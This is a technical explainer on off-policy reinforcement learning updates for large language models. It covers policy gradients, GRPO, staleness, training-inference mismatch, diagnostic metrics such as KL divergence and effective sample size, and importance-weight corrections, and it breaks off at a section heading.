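# Off-policy updates in reinforcement learning for large language models

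## What on-policy and off-policy updates are

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the model has learned to predict text. For example, the model attempts a maths problem, a program checks the answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers that pass more likely. In the simplest arrangement, called on-policy, the model learns only from answers it has just given. Often the answers come from another source, most commonly an earlier version of the same model. An update computed from those answers is off-policy, and it can change the model in ways that its current behaviour does not justify.

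A few terms come first. The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *response* is everything the model generates for one prompt or task (papers also say rollout or trajectory). The model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

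*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old one with that token appended. This basic environment is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The *reward* $R(x,y)$ is typically a single number given at the end, such as +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

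### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the reward of each response weighted by how often the policy gives it:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

Improving $J$ by small steps requires its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest. The rewards do not depend on the weights, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities, and $\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x)$. In this form the sum runs over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. An identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, turns it into something a sampler can estimate:

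$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the basis of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The algorithm samples a response from the policy, computes the direction that would make this response more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and takes a small step along the result. A positive reward makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Each sample gives a noisy estimate of $\nabla J$, but the expected value of the estimate is exactly $\nabla J$.

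The average comes out right only because of the factor $\pi(y \mid x)$ in the sum. Nobody multiplies by that factor when running the algorithm. Sampling supplies it, since a response with probability 0.3 turns up in 30% of the samples. If some other policy $\mu$ supplies the samples, responses turn up with frequency $\mu(y \mid x)$ instead, and the same recipe averages to

$$\sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

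which in general is not the gradient of $J$. An update is *accurate*, in the sense used from here on, if its expectation equals the gradient of the current policy's own expected reward. REINFORCE is accurate when the samples come from the current policy. It loses that guarantee when they come from elsewhere.

Practitioners rarely use the raw reward. They subtract a number $b$, the *baseline*, and call the difference $R - b$ the *advantage*. Suppose every response to some prompt earns between 8 and 10. The raw reward would then reinforce all of them, good and bad, and learning would rely on the good ones getting slightly bigger pushes. With a baseline of 9, the better responses get a positive advantage and the worse ones a negative advantage. An update with negative advantage is a *penalty*: it lowers the probability of the response. Subtracting a baseline does not disturb the average on-policy,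 because the extra term is

$$b \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

so a well-chosen baseline reduces the noise and leaves the expected gradient alone. (This cancellation, too, needs the factor $\pi$, and it generally fails for samples from $\mu$.)

### On-policy, off-policy and offline

The *current policy*, $\pi$, is the model whose weights the training procedure is updating, and the *behaviour policy*, $\mu$, is the model that produced the training data. An *on-policy* update uses responses sampled from $\pi$, while an *off-policy* update uses responses sampled from a different policy. A *naive* off-policy update treats the data as though $\pi$ had produced it, which amounts to running REINFORCE on samples from $\mu$.

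Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish offline learning from classic off-policy learning. In classic off-policy learning, the system keeps collecting data. Each new version of the policy adds its experience to a store, and the next version learns from everything in the store. In *offline* learning, the system trains on a dataset collected once, with a behaviour policy that may be unknown, and gets no new experience until training is over. A system that still collects data will eventually act on its mistaken estimates and get results that contradict them, while an offline learner gets no such correction. Levine and colleagues report that many methods that can handle off-policy data often fail to learn effectively from a purely offline dataset.

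*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) notes that language model training is rarely truly on-policy in practice, because generation runs in parallel with the updates or in a separate process. Generating responses also takes a lot of computation, which is a reason to use each one more than once, and sometimes the useful responses come from an expert or another model. When $\mu$ is an earlier version of $\pi$, the *staleness* of the data is the number of updates made since $\mu$'s weights were current.

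### Three responses, two gradients

A toy example shows how much the source of the data can matter. A prompt has only three possible responses. Response A is correct and earns +1, while B and C are wrong and earn −1 each. The behaviour policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The current policy gives them 0.29, 0.01 and 0.70. It has nearly stopped producing B, but most of B's probability has moved to C, which is also wrong.

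Suppose a simplified model has one adjustable number per response, a *logit* $z_k$, and converts logits to probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. (A real model has logits for tokens, and its weights affect many responses at once.) For a response $y$, the derivative of $\log \pi_y$ with respect to $z_k$ is then $1 - \pi_k$ if $k = y$ and $-\pi_k$ otherwise.

Putting this into the on-policy sum, with no baseline, gives a compact expression for the expected gradient on each logit:

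$$\pi_k \,\big(R_k - J(\pi)\big), \qquad J(\pi) = 0.29 - 0.01 - 0.70 = -0.42$$

For A this is 0.29 × 1.42 = +0.412, for B it is 0.01 × (−0.58) = −0.006, and for C it is 0.70 × (−0.58) = −0.406. The update raises A, the right answer, and lowers C, the wrong answer the model usually gives, by nearly as much. B barely moves because the model rarely gives it.

The naive off-policy update has the frequencies of $\mu$ in place of those of $\pi$, but the derivative still involves $\pi$. The expected gradient on each logit is

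$$\mu_k R_k - \pi_k \bar R_\mu, \qquad \bar R_\mu = 0.2 - 0.6 - 0.2 = -0.6$$

where $\bar R_\mu$ is the average reward in the old data. This works out at 0.2 + 0.174 for A, −0.6 + 0.006 for B, and −0.2 + 0.42 for C.

| Response | Reward | Behaviour policy μ | Current policy π | On-policy gradient | Naive off-policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | +1 | 0.2 | 0.29 | +0.412 | +0.374 |
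| B (wrong) | −1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | −0.006 | −0.594 |
| C (wrong) | −1 | 0.2 | 0.70 | −0.406 | +0.22 |

So the naive update raises the logit of C, the wrong answer that the model now gives most often, even though every copy of C in the data has a negative reward. This happens because the old data contains three copies of B for every copy of C. The penalties on B add 0.42 to C's logit, while the penalties on C subtract 0.06 and the reinforcement of A subtracts 0.14.

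"Promotes" here means that the logit goes up. The probability may still fall, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. A's logit rises faster than C's, so for a small step C's probability still falls, at about 15% of the on-policy rate. Expected reward still improves, but at only about a fifth of the on-policy rate for the same step size. It would not take much to make the naive update harmful. If the current policy were 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89, the same old data would raise C's probability, lower A's and reduce expected reward, while the on-policy gradient would still point toward higher expected reward.

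### Why on-policy penalties fade

Because of the factor $\pi_k$ at the front of the on-policy expression, the expected penalty on a response shrinks as the response becomes rare, without a separate rule to switch it off. When the current policy was still identical to $\mu$, the gradient on B's logit was 0.6 × (−0.4), or −0.24. Once B's probability has fallen to 0.01, the gradient is −0.006.

In on-policy training, the penalty on B becomes less frequent as B becomes rarer, but the size of each penalty does not shrink. A thousand responses from the current policy contain about ten copies of B, and each one still contributes −0.99 to the gradient on B's logit. Le Roux and colleagues make the same point about REINFORCE in general, noting that a response to which the policy gives a small probability is unlikely to appear in on-policy data. A thousand responses from $\mu$, however, contain about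 six hundred copies of B no matter how rare B has become under the current policy. Over the same stretch of training, the naive gradient on B's logit has therefore more than doubled in size, from −0.24 to −0.594, even though the model now rarely produces B.

The fading applies equally to good responses. A correct answer that the policy almost never gives therefore receives almost no reinforcement, and on-policy learning can take a long time to find it. This is one reason to want off-policy data, apart from saving computation.

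### Why Q-learning escapes the problem

Not all of reinforcement learning depends on who chose the actions. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, does not adjust a policy directly. It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$: the total reward to expect from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After observing one action, its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, the algorithm moves the estimate towards a target:

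$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The update doesn't include the behaviour policy's probabilities. Once $s$ and $a$ are given, the reward and the next state depend only on the environment, and the next state is valued using the best action according to the current estimates, whatever the behaviour policy did next. The behaviour policy determines only which state-action pairs are visited. If the estimates are stored in a table, Q-learning converges to the correct values as long as every pair keeps being updated and the step size meets standard conditions.

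In the three-response example, Q-learning would learn the values +1, −1 and −1, and then choose A. The old data contains far more of B than of anything else, but once the estimate for B reaches −1, the bracketed term in the update is zero and further copies of B change nothing. A policy-gradient penalty has no such target value. REINFORCE estimates an average over the policy's own behaviour, so it needs either samples from that policy or *importance ratios*, which reweight each sample by its probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\mu$.

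That makes it a little surprising that language model training relies mostly on policy gradients. Yang and colleagues trace the preference to features of the setting. A language model already outputs a probability for every possible next token, so it is a policy from the start, whereas turning it into an estimator of values takes additional design work. It can also answer the same prompt fifty times, while a robot cannot easily return to the same state that often. The average reward of those answers makes a decent baseline, which removes much of the need for a *critic*, a second network that estimates values and is typically as large as the language model itself. Q-learning also has the problem that its guarantee holds for tables, and no table can list every partial text. When a neural network replaces the table and learns from its own estimates on off-policy data, those estimates can diverge.

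For now, the usual choice is an algorithm whose accuracy depends on where its data came from, but some value-based methods are exceptions. ILQL learns values from a fixed dataset and uses them to adjust the model's token probabilities during generation. Q-SFT recasts Q-learning as a modified form of supervised fine-tuning in which the token probabilities encode the values. ShiQ uses rewards from several steps ahead to improve the estimates. Yang and colleagues cite gains in sample efficiency for some of these methods, but they count only a limited number of such works and consider the practical role of value-based training an open question.

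### GRPO

The best-known of these algorithms is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper relative of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a critic. GRPO drops the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses from the policy as it stood at the start of the round, which is $\mu$ in the present notation, and scores each response against the others in its group. With $r_i$ for the reward of response $y_i$ and $|y_i|$ for its length in tokens, it averages a term $g_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each response and then over the group, and maximises the expected result:

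$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{g_{i,t}}{|y_i|}\right], \qquad g_{i,t}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\mu(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}, \qquad \hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of four with one correct answer (+1) and three wrong ones (−1), the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The importance ratio of a single token is $\rho_{i,t}$, and *clipping* limits its effect by setting the token's gradient to zero once the ratio rises above $1+\epsilon$ in a response with positive advantage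 or falls below $1-\epsilon$ in one with negative advantage. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which both train models to use tools in mathematics, use this objective with small variations. Both omit an optional term that keeps the policy near a reference model by limiting the *KL divergence* between them, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ.

Whether GRPO counts as on-policy is partly a matter of convention. Yang and colleagues class both it and PPO as on-policy because the ratio only corrects the minor shift that builds up while the algorithm works through one batch. By the stricter definition above, only the first update on each batch is on-policy. If the trainer makes $N$ updates per batch, the last one uses data with a staleness of $N-1$, or more if the responses were already old when they reached the trainer. The distance between $\pi$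 and $\mu$ matters more than the label, and it may grow from negligible after two updates to large after two hundred.

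## Finding out how off-policy the data is

Reusing a batch is only one way for the behaviour policy μ to differ from the current policy π. The table lists eight.

| How the data arises | What differs from fresh samples of π | Are μ's probabilities available? | Does training usually apply penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several updates per batch | The weights, by up to N − 1 updates | Yes | Yes |
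| Generation in parallel with training | The weights, which can even change partway through a response | Yes, if the generator records them | Yes |
| A separate generation engine | The arithmetic, even with identical weights | Only from that engine | Yes |
| Replayed responses | The weights, often by many updates | Yes, if stored with the response | Sometimes; some methods replay only successes |
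| Another model's demonstrations | The whole model | Rarely | Rarely; training mostly imitates them |
| Fixed preference data | The whole model, or a human writer | Rarely | Yes, on the rejected response |
| A prompt altered after sampling | The context in which μ produced the response | Yes, for the original prompt | Depends on the purpose |
| A reward revised later | The reward, and the weights if updates came in between | Yes, if stored | Often, if the revision follows a discovery of misconduct |

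Revising the reward does not make data off-policy. An update with the new reward is still accurate if the weights have not changed since sampling, but a delay gives them time to change. Correcting for that change with an importance ratio requires μ's probabilities, because the ratio has one of them as its denominator. The documentation of verl, an open-source training library, lists different workers, replay buffers and stale checkpoints as behaviour policies that the same correction can handle. Demonstrations and preference pairs usually come as text without these probabilities, so the ratio cannot be computed for them.

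*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) points out that selection can also bias the data. If the trainer drops some responses because of their reward, or long responses miss their batch and end up in a later one, the batch is no longer a fair sample from μ, and recorded token probabilities would not reveal this.

### Same weights, different probabilities

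Most training systems use a *generation engine*, such as vLLM or SGLang, to write responses quickly and a separate *training engine*, such as FSDP or Megatron, to compute the gradients. The two engines do not assign the same probability to every token, even with the same weights and the same text. Researchers call this gap *training-inference mismatch*. The generation engine samples the tokens, so its distribution is μ, and the data is slightly off-policy even when staleness is zero.

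Rounding is the basic cause of the mismatch. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1000, because it rounds each 4 away. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1010. A language model does a huge number of such sums, and the order of addition depends on the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. The two engines often use different kernels. Even one deterministic kernel can give different results for the same text, because a change in batch size can change how the chip divides up the work. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) traces the mismatch to different implementations and to different orders of addition within an implementation.

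The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. In FP16, which also takes 16 bits but covers a narrower range, they are about 0.001 apart. Some systems generate in 8-bit formats to save time, which widens the gap further.

In mixture-of-experts models, rounding differences can also change which weights process a token. At each layer, a router picks a few *experts*, or sub-networks, to process the token. If a small rounding difference changes that choice, the token goes through different weights, which changes the input to every later layer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the logits of the two engines. In a dense model, which has no routing, the differences were close to zero, about the size expected from BF16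 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were also small, but a few were very large, and these grew as the engines chose different experts at more layers.

Yu and colleagues also show why the same disagreement matters more for some tokens than for others. Let $p$ be the training engine's probability for the sampled token and $q$ the generation engine's, and let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between their log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Then

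$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a token at $p = 0.5$ has a ratio of 1.32, while a token at $p = 0.99$ has a ratio of 1.006. The measured spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on the model's confidence, so the extreme ratios occur mostly on tokens the model was unsure about. Those may well be the tokens where the reasoning could go in different directions.

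### Whether the mismatch causes collapse

In August 2025 Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that one of the two engines, vLLM or FSDP, could give certain tokens a probability of 1 while the other gave them a probability of 0. The following month Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described four failed GRPO runs on Qwen3-14B-Base, which they were training to use tools over several turns. The gradient norms suddenly exploded in both the on-policy and the off-policy runs. This made the mismatch between engines a plausible cause, but the evidence was indirect because there was no run without the mismatch to compare against.

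To isolate the effect of mismatch between the generation and training engines, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, a generation engine whose token probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM. The first comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so none of the data was stale. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then declined, its training reward falling from 0.574 to 0.255. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.753. This is good evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run, though the experiments cover only mathematics.

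In a vLLM run that trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the mean difference in log-probability between the training and generation engines stayed low in every batch, but a few tokens had differences near 1.0. For those tokens, one engine's probability was about 2.7 times the other's. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the optimiser improves the training engine's version of the model in ways that do not carry over to the generation engine's version. In a small check over the first ten steps of a run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to what their advantage indicated, compared with none when using VeXact.

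It is less clear whether the mismatch stays the same size during training. Li, Zhou and Lan measured a steady 0.02 nats per token with an 8-bit generator (a *nat* is the unit of a natural logarithm). *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the size of the mismatch depends on where the model is in weight space, and that smaller updates suppress it. Both could be right, because Li, Zhou and Lan kept their runs to 40 steps to take most measurements before anything collapsed, and so would have missed a mismatch that grows late in training.

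### Fixes for the mismatch

VeXact offers the most complete fix. It runs the same model code in both engines, with kernels that always add in the same order whatever the batch size. This is slower because fixed orders rule out some optimisations. A faster option is to change the number format. Zhong and colleagues cite two groups who found training more stable in FP16 than in BF16. For mixture-of-experts models, *routing replay* makes the training engine reuse the experts that the generation engine picked, which removes differences in expert choice but leaves those caused by rounding.

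Another approach corrects the update without changing the engines. In their workshop paper *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, Yao and colleagues multiplied each token's contribution by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, capped at a maximum. They reported better training in BF16 and stable training with heavily quantised generation. Li, Zhou and Lan tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit generator. Test accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle was 26.4% without correction and 43.2% with capped ratios, compared with 46.5% when training used the ordinary 16-bit generator. *Score centering*, which subtracts the average gradient that the generator's token probabilities would produce at each position, also reached 46.5%. In Zhong and colleagues' GRPO experiments, capped token ratios came close to the VeXact run when combined with a rule that discards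 any response whose accumulated mismatch is too large. They caution that the thresholds are largely guesswork without VeXact to compare against.

Fixing the mismatch between engines does not reduce staleness. Training on old responses can be far off-policy even when the engines match perfectly, so the measurements need to cover both mismatch and staleness.

### Recording the probabilities at generation time

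The first step is to store, for each token, the probability with which the generation engine drew it and the version of the weights in use. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) log both in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*. The version has to be recorded for each token because some systems replace the weights in the middle of a response, so the early tokens of a long response come from older weights than the late ones. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) do this after every update in *PipelineRL*.

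The recorded probabilities are wrong if the engine samples only from the most likely tokens (*top-p* sampling) but reports the probabilities from before the other tokens were excluded. Yao and colleagues had to patch vLLM to return the probabilities it used for sampling. The trainer should also receive token IDs instead of text, because tokenizing the text again may produce a different sequence.

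Recomputing the probabilities later in the training engine, instead of recording them during generation, can hide how off-policy the data is. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and refreshed the generator's weights only every 96 updates. The library recomputed the denominator of the ratio with the current weights at the start of each update. Because there was one update per batch, the ratio was always 1 and the logged clip fraction was exactly zero throughout. Meanwhile, the KL divergence between generator and trainer reached 7 to 9 nats per token, and accuracy peaked at 73–74% before falling below 30% in all three runs. When the ratios were computed against the recorded probabilities and capped, the same set-up finished at 76–79%.

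Pan's experiments also show that the log needs to record which batch each update used. A replay queue meant to deliver data 32 updates old had nothing that old at the start, so it served the same 48 responses for the first 33 updates. The logged age of the data followed the plan exactly, so it didn't reveal the repetition. All four runs with capped ratios later fell to almost zero reward, while the same method learned steadily with a new batch at every update.

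Recomputation is useful as an addition to the record. Let $\tilde\mu$ be the model with the generator's old weights, evaluated in the training engine. The gap for each token then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\tilde\mu(y_t)}}_{\text{staleness}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\tilde\mu(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}$$

Each probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Li, Zhou and Lan use this split to decide what to fix. Copying the current weights to the generator resets the first part to zero but does not reduce the second.

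### Staleness

If token $t$ came from weight version $v_t$ and the trainer uses the response at version $j$, the mean staleness of the response is

$$\bar k = j - \bar v = (c - \bar v) + (j - c)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of $v_t$ over the response's tokens and $c$ is the trainer's version when the response was finished. Li, Ling and colleagues call the two terms generation staleness and waiting staleness. Suppose version 10 wrote 60% of a response and version 12 the rest, the trainer was at version 12 when the response ended, and it uses the response at version 15. The generation staleness is 1.2, the waiting staleness is 3, and the total is 4.2. A large waiting term points to a backlog that the operator can clear, while a large generation term may only mean that the response was long. Discarding responses by total staleness would tend to throw out the harder problems.

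Staleness counts updates without measuring how far each one moved the policy, so a staleness limit alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Li, Zhou and Lan found that runs at half the learning rate followed the same curve as the original runs when plotted against learning rate times number of steps, so a staleness of 20 at one learning rate resembled a staleness of 40 at half that rate. In Piché and colleagues' experiments, the oldest tokens were older than in any of the conventional runs used for comparison, but the data was about as close to on-policy as with eight updates per batch, measured by effective sample size (defined below). Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, train with a lag of more than 400 updates, using an objective designed for it.

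### Token ratios

The ratio $\rho_t = \pi(y_t)/\mu(y_t)$ measures the movement directly. Since ratios of 2 and ½ are equally far from 1, the logarithm is easier to work with, and Li, Ling and colleagues summarise a partly written response by its mean absolute log-ratio:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\big|\log\pi(y_t) - \log\mu(y_t)\big|$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens so far. A low value means the newer weights assign the text probabilities similar to those of the weights that generated it, however old the text is.

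The mean is not enough on its own, because a few extreme tokens can cause most of the harm. The largest ratio in the batch and the share of tokens outside the clipping range are also easy to log. But these all measure individual tokens, and a response can be very unlikely under π even if none of its tokens stands out.

### KL divergence

The KL divergence averages the log-ratio over responses from μ:

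$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\mu(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}\right]$$

The simplest estimate is the mean of $-\log\rho_t$ over the sampled tokens. Positive and negative terms cancel, so the mean can be close to zero even when the probabilities of individual tokens have changed a lot. The alternative $\rho_t - 1 - \log\rho_t$ has the same expected value and is never negative, so its terms cannot cancel.

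The KL divergence also depends on its direction. In the three-response example, where μ was (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and π is (0.29, 0.01, 0.70), KL(μ‖π) is 2.13 nats and KL(π‖μ) is 0.94. KL(μ‖π) is large because μ often produced response B and π now rarely does. KL(π‖μ) averages over responses from π, so B has little effect on it.

Both estimates above use text that μ wrote, so they can miss serious changes in how π behaves on other text. Li, Zhou and Lan trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with clipping and centering but never refreshed the generator. Two of the three runs collapsed into answers of about 26 tokens, while the KL on the generator's own text stayed within the range of healthy runs. The model had changed on text that the old generator's responses never reached. Scoring fresh responses from π under μ did reveal the change. Around 90% of their divergence came from tokens to which the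 old model gave a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14% before the collapses. Running this check now and then requires generating some new responses, but a log of old responses can't replace it.

### Effective sample size

A correction with importance ratios can remove the error in the expected gradient and still leave an estimate too noisy to use. *Effective sample size* measures that loss. For $n$ samples with weights $w_i$, the normalised form that Piché and colleagues use is

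$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals 1 when all weights are equal, as they are when the data is on-policy, and falls towards $1/n$ when one sample has nearly all the weight. In the three-response example it is about 35%, so a thousand old responses are about as informative as 350 fresh ones. The result depends heavily on whether $w$ is the ratio of one token or of a whole response, because a response's ratio is the product of its token ratios, and small deviations accumulate.

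Take a response of $T$ tokens whose log-ratios are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variances add up, so the log of the response's weight has variance $s^2 = T\sigma^2$. Assume it follows a normal distribution, which makes the weight log-normal. Importance weights average 1 under μ, and this forces the mean of the log to be $-s^2/2$. The mean squared weight is then

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \exp\!\left(2\cdot\left(-\tfrac{s^2}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4s^2\right) = e^{s^2}$$

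and since the mean weight is 1, the effective sample size in a large batch is $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{-T\sigma^2}$. For 2,000 tokens:

| Standard deviation of token log-ratios | KL per token (nats) | ESS of token weights | ESS of response weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 99.96% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 99.75% | 0.7% |

In the second row, a batch of 1,024 responses has an effective sample size of about seven, even though a typical token's probability has changed by only 5% and both token-level metrics look excellent.

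Real data is probably worse, because neighbouring tokens tend to shift together. A correlation of only 0.01 between every pair of tokens in the response would make the variance in the first row 21 times larger and reduce the 45% to almost zero. Heavy tails also make the problem worse. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Li, Zhou and Lan found that the effective sample size of the token weights fell below one half at step 11, although the log-normal formula predicted step 14.

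An update can still be usable when the response-level figure is poor. In the runs with an 8-bit generator, the summed log-ratio of long responses was 8.9 nats, yet the remaining bias in the centred gradient was no larger than the ordinary noise between batches. Such a figure rules out weighting whole responses, but it is weaker evidence against methods that weight each token separately.

Effective sample size can also miss a mismatch when μ rarely produces the responses that π now favors. Suppose π gives half its probability to a response that μ gave one time in a million, and has halved the probability of every other response. Almost any batch sampled from μ will contain only weights of 0.5, so the estimated effective sample size will be a perfect 1, while the true value is about 0.000004. The mean weight reveals the problem because it is 0.5 when it should be 1. The documentation for Swift,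 another training library, recommends logging both measures to judge the weights, and gives 1.0 as the ideal mean weight.

### Which readings changed before a collapse

Token-level effective sample size has the best record so far, though the evidence is narrow. In Li, Zhou and Lan's runs with a stale generator and capped ratios, the model began to diverge from on-policy training at the step where effective sample size fell below one half. By step 30, its divergence was 152 times the level between two independent on-policy runs. When they refreshed the generator each time effective sample size fell below one half, the divergence at step 40 dropped from 115 times that level to 2.6 times, but one of the three refreshed runs still collapsed. The threshold comes from 40-step runs of small models on one puzzle task, so it is only a reasonable starting point.

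KL divergence does not always rise before performance falls. In Pan's failing runs, it grew by four orders of magnitude, and accuracy dropped late in that growth. Ritter and colleagues also cite earlier work in which sudden rises contributed to collapse. But when Zhong and colleagues computed it against recomputed probabilities, it stayed flat for the first 700 steps of a run, and reward had already fallen from about 0.87 to 0.40 by then. The gradient norm in that run also spiked only after the first decline in reward.

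### Rewarded and penalised responses

Zhong and colleagues did find an early change in that run when they split the tokens by the sign of the advantage. They calculated how much each token's ratio altered its contribution to the training loss. With matched engines, the result did not depend on which engine supplied the denominator. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, the results for rewarded and penalised tokens diverged, and the shift was larger for the penalised ones. The overall KL was still close to that of the healthy run.

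Staleness can produce a similar split. Li, Zhou and Lan trained with a stale generator and score centering, and after 20 steps the mean log-ratio was −0.66 on penalised tokens and −0.37 on rewarded ones. With capped importance ratios, the two means matched. The difference arises because repeated penalties push the ratios on penalised tokens further and further below 1.

An average over the whole batch can hide this. In the three-response example, the rewarded response A has a ratio of 1.45, and the penalised responses B and C have ratios of 0.017 and 3.5. The average ratio over the old data is exactly 1, but among the penalised responses, copies of B make up three quarters of the samples and only 1.4% of the importance weight.

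So each measurement above is worth logging separately for positive and negative advantages, along with the share of penalised tokens whose ratio has fallen below some low value such as 0.1. Swift has an optional mask that uses such a measurement to drop responses that have moved past a set threshold, but only those with negative advantages.

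## Correcting the update with importance weights

A trainer that has recorded μ's probabilities can use them to repair the naive update. It multiplies each response's contribution by the response's importance ratio, $w(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. In the average over samples from μ, the denominator cancels the frequency with which μ produced the response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = \nabla J$$

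In the three-response example, the weights are 1.45 for A, 0.017 for B and 3.5 for C. Multiplying them by the old frequencies of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 gives 0.29, 0.01 and 0.70, which are the current policy's own probabilities. The expected gradient is therefore +0.412, −0.006 and −0.406, the same as on-policy. B still makes up 60% of the data, but each copy counts for a sixtieth of a response. With the weights, a baseline again leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because its extra term sums to zero.

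The correction is unbiased under two conditions. First, the behaviour policy μ must give some probability to every response that π can produce, because reweighting cannot account for responses that μ never samples. Language models normally satisfy this because a softmax gives every token a positive probability, but top-p sampling breaks it by setting the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. Second, the trainer must know μ's probabilities, since any error in them makes the weights wrong too.

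### Long responses

Importance weights correct the update on average, but individual batches can be too inaccurate to be useful. The weight of a response is the product of its token ratios, $w(y) = \prod_t \rho_t$. If each token of a 1,000-token response is 1% less likely under π than under μ, the weight is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. If each is 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000.

The effective sample size of whole responses shrinks exponentially with length because the variance of their weights grows exponentially. If the token ratios, which average 1 under μ, have variance $v$ at every position whatever the preceding text, the variance of the response's weight is

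$$\mathrm{Var}_\mu(w) = (1+v)^T - 1$$

If the standard deviation per token is 0.1, $v$ is 0.01, and the variance is 1.7 for a 100-token response and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token response.

The average weight is still exactly 1, but most weights are close to zero and a very few are enormous. A typical batch contains none of the enormous ones, so the update is much too small. When one does appear, it dominates the batch. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) conclude in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that this makes full-response weighting impractical for language models.

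### Off-policy evaluation, Retrace and V-trace

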